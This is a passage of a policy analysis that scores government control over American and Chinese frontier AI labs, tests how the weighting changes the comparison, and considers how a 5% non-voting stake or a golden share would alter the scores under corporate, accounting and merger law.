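| What to build | 0–4: Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable returned | 0–3: officials reportedly stopped companies from ordering an Nvidia chip |
| When to deploy | 2–3: officials delayed GPT-5.6 and kept Fable off the market for nineteen days | 2: labs wait for registration before a public launch |
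| Whom to sell to | 3: Anthropic had to shut out foreign customers | 0–1: DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered for export |
| Whom to hire | 0–3: Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use its best models | 0–3: officials reportedly restricted specialists' travel |
| What to publish | 0–1: Anthropic promised to show officials its misuse reports first | 0–1: the two labs reportedly registered before releasing models openly |
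| Average | 1.0–2.8 | 0.4–2.0 |

The score of 4 for what to build is generous, because the classifier was one safeguard and not a whole model. The score of 3 for customers is better supported. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Trump administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, puts the first group of GPT-5.6 customers at around twenty vetted partners. Even if officials approved each of them, that would still be a veto, and a 4 requires officials to make a lab serve a customer it did not want.

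The US government scores higher on powers used, but this may be largely because the public can find out more about what it does. When American officials act against a lab, the company can publish a statement, its customers can sue and members of Congress can question the people responsible. Several of the Chinese entries rest on unnamed sources or a social media post. A well-documented refusal to register a leading Chinese model would raise China's deployment score to 3.

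A state can also use a power that it does not clearly hold. The low end for American deployment is 1 in the table of powers held but 2 in the table of powers used, because officials delayed GPT-5.6 with a request and gave no legal basis for it. A power can also affect a lab without being used. If a lab drops a plan because it expects the state to refuse it, the score for use does not rise. Adding the two scores would count some powers twice and miss others, so it is better to keep them separate.

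### How much do the weights matter?

The averages above give each decision a weight of 20%, which is hard to justify, because a ban on releases would hurt a lab far more than a ban on publishing. To test how much the weights matter, take the midpoint of each range for the powers held. The American midpoints, in the order of the table, are 2.5, 2, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The Chinese ones are 2, 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Now give one decision 60% of the weight and the other four 10% each. With most of the weight on deployment, for example, the American score is

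0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × (2.5 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.5) = 2.05.

| Weights | American lab | Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 60% on what to build | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| 60% on when to deploy | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| 60% on whom to sell to | 2.55 | 1.75 |
| 60% on whom to hire | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 60% on what to publish | 1.80 | 2.00 |

The ranking changes twice, and a much smaller adjustment to the weights would also change it. If deployment's weight rises from 20% to 28% and the remaining weight is divided equally, the Chinese lab moves ahead. Anyone who already believes that one government has more control can therefore find reasonable weights that support that belief.

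The spacing of the scale also matters. Averaging the scores treats the step from delaying to vetoing as equal to the step from vetoing to directing, and there is no good reason to think they are equal. If the power to direct scored 8 instead of 4, the American midpoint would rise from 2.1 to 2.9 and the Chinese one would stay at 2.0.

An average can also hide complete control of one decision. A state that can tell a lab exactly which models to build but has no power over anything else scores 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.8. A state that is only entitled to a report on each of the five decisions averages 1.0, although it cannot change anything the lab does. Listing the five scores avoids this problem, and a reader who wants a single number would learn more from the highest score than from the average. Even the full list leaves out control over the lab's computing power and over the choice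 of its chief executive.

### Levers, stages and country scores

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke approached the problem without scoring individual decisions. They listed thirteen sets of levers that the US government might use to gain control over AI labs, and called the gradual use of these levers "soft nationalization". In total nationalization, by contrast, the state takes over both ownership and control. Their list covers research, customers and deployment, but also computing power, security rules, board seats, the appointment of executives, shareholdings and special taxes.

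Within most sets, the levers run from mild to severe. For customers, a lab could be required to tell the government who its main ones are, to get approval before signing important contracts, or to distribute only through a government agency. These would score 1, 3 and 4 on the scale above. The list is better than the five decisions at catching indirect routes to control, such as a permit for computing power. But it covers what a government could do, so the number of levers available does not show that a lab is under control. Cheng and Katzke accepted an objection that monitoring and oversight alone should not be called "soft nationalization".

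*AI Policy Levers*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, keeps closer to existing law. For each federal power, it sets out the legal basis and past uses, then assesses how plausibly officials could apply it to AI. This makes it easier to distinguish powers that officials already have from those Congress would have to create.

The Cairo Review, which focuses on custody, access, releases and who has the final decision, expects American control to grow in three stages:

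- visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and security requirements;
- conditional permission, through approval of some deployments, lists of trusted users and limits on releasing weights;
- operational integration, through classified development, government priority on hardware and power, and secure facilities for selected models.

Visibility corresponds roughly to a score of 1 and conditional permission to a score of 2 or 3. Integration is harder to place, because a lab can work closely with the military and still refuse an order. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that close cooperation did not give officials the final decision. The stages also don't have to come in order. Anthropic had engineers inside the National Security Agency before the government had any settled procedure for approving releases.

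The Cairo Review also judges that China is closer to "functional state steering" than the United States, although farther from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume. The scores above do not match that judgement, mainly because the magazine counts general tools such as state procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative guidance, while the scores include only documented powers over a lab's decisions. The magazine's judgement may well be right, but it would be difficult to check. It finds the American labs closer to the state in one respect, because it sees no evidence that Chinese labs have become deeply involved in military work.

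Country-level indicators are much more systematic. OECD's *Product Market Regulation Indicators* convert national authorities' answers to a long questionnaire into scores from 0 to 6, where a lower score means rules that favour competition. One component counts how many of 24 sectors contain at least one firm that the government controls, including through special voting rights. The OECD then combines this with the quality of governance in state-owned firms:

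scope of state control × (governance of state-owned firms ÷ 6).

A country that scores 4 for scope and 3 for governance gets 4 × 3/6 = 2 for public ownership. If its governance score worsened to 6, the result would double to 4 even though the state controlled no more firms than before. Weighting scope by governance in this way suits an indicator of distorted competition, but not a measure of control.

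The OECD also gives equal weights to the components at each higher step, so averaging can again hide an extreme score. Its questions mostly cover written law, so a request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 would barely affect the score. The OECD's country note ranks the United States ninth of 43 countries for limited public ownership and 41st for the governance of state-owned firms, based on rules in force on 1 January 2024. The overall US score was worse than the average for OECD members, and the OECD's *How does China compare?* reports that China's was too. Both results predate the American interventions of 2025 and 2026, and neither describes any particular AI lab.

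The OECD's advantage is that each score traces back to a specific answer, which OECD staff check against the law. A measure for AI labs could do the same, and publishing the legal text or documented event behind every score would be more useful than searching for better weights.

### A lab that gives the state 5%

Suppose the American lab now gives the government 5% of its shares, all non-voting. OpenAI discussed a stake of that size, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Sam Altman suggested leading AI companies generally should offer one.

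None of the verdicts in the table changes. The government still has no votes under Delaware law. Under IFRS 10 it now has variable returns, but it does not control the lab because it has no power over the lab's research and sales. A non-voting 5% stake with no other rights or ties would be a weaker case for material influence than Google's position at Anthropic, which Britain's CMA did not count as material influence. The five scores also stay the same, because owning the shares adds no power over any decision.

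The stake could still make officials reluctant to act against the lab. To limit that danger, Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes putting the shares in a public fund separate from the ministry that regulates or buys AI, suspending or capping the shares' voting rights, and giving the government no special power over models' outputs. Those terms would keep the shareholding passive, but a president who cared about the fund's value would still oversee the export controls.

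The size of a stake matters much more if it carries votes. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, contrasts OpenAI's proposal with Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, and asks which kinds of ownership share out the gains and which strengthen oversight. A non-voting 5% stake only shares out the gains. A stake with exactly 50% of the votes would fall just short of a majority, but if only 80% of all votes were cast at a meeting, the government would have 62.5% of those cast. That would normally be enough to choose the board of an ordinary company, but not Anthropic's, unless the law also overrode the rights of the founders and the trust.

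### A lab that accepts a golden share

R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) discusses the Altman and Sanders proposals in a critical history of government equity in technology companies. A golden share is nearly the opposite of a non-voting stake. Suppose the lab gives the government a golden share with no economic value, and the lab's charter bars it from offering a new model to anyone outside the company without the government's written consent.

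The government is still not a controlling stockholder under Delaware law, because it has no votes in board elections. It also does not control the lab under IFRS 10, because it receives no returns from the lab. But the veto covers the lab's main activity, so an accountant would find it hard to treat it as merely a protective right. The veto might also raise doubts about whether the lab's parent still had enough power to include the lab in its accounts.

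The result is most likely to change under EU merger law. The European Commission treats a veto over new products as an important factor in assessing control when new products are central to competition, and a frontier lab competes largely by releasing better models. The government would also find it harder to rely on the exception for public authorities, because its power would come from a share in the company rather than a general law.

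Under national accounting rules, the lab could count as public or private. Whether a golden share counts as control depends on the powers it gives and whether the conditions for using them exist, and for the lab they would exist at every release. Britain's statisticians classified housing associations as public partly because the regulator could refuse consent to individual sales. If American statisticians reasoned the same way about releases, all the lab's debt would become public debt.

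Once the government has a definite veto over every release, the deployment score narrows from a range of 1–3 to 3. The lowest possible average rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the highest stays at 3.4, so the midpoint rises by only 0.2, from 2.1 to 2.3.

The veto's effect would depend partly on who else could stop a release. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, and the nonprofit's safety committee can halt its release. The government's refusal would change the outcome only for models that both were willing to release. The comparison is harder for Anthropic, because the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on such decisions.

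The grounds for refusal would matter at least as much. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants the state to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Officials would then have to persuade a judge. With a golden share like the one in US Steel, they could block a model without giving a reason, and could ask for a change to it, or for something unrelated, in return for consent.

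The wording of the charter could also turn the veto into a power to direct. If the lab also needed consent to withdraw a model, it would have to keep running it, much as US Steel has to keep its plants open. The deployment score would then be 4.
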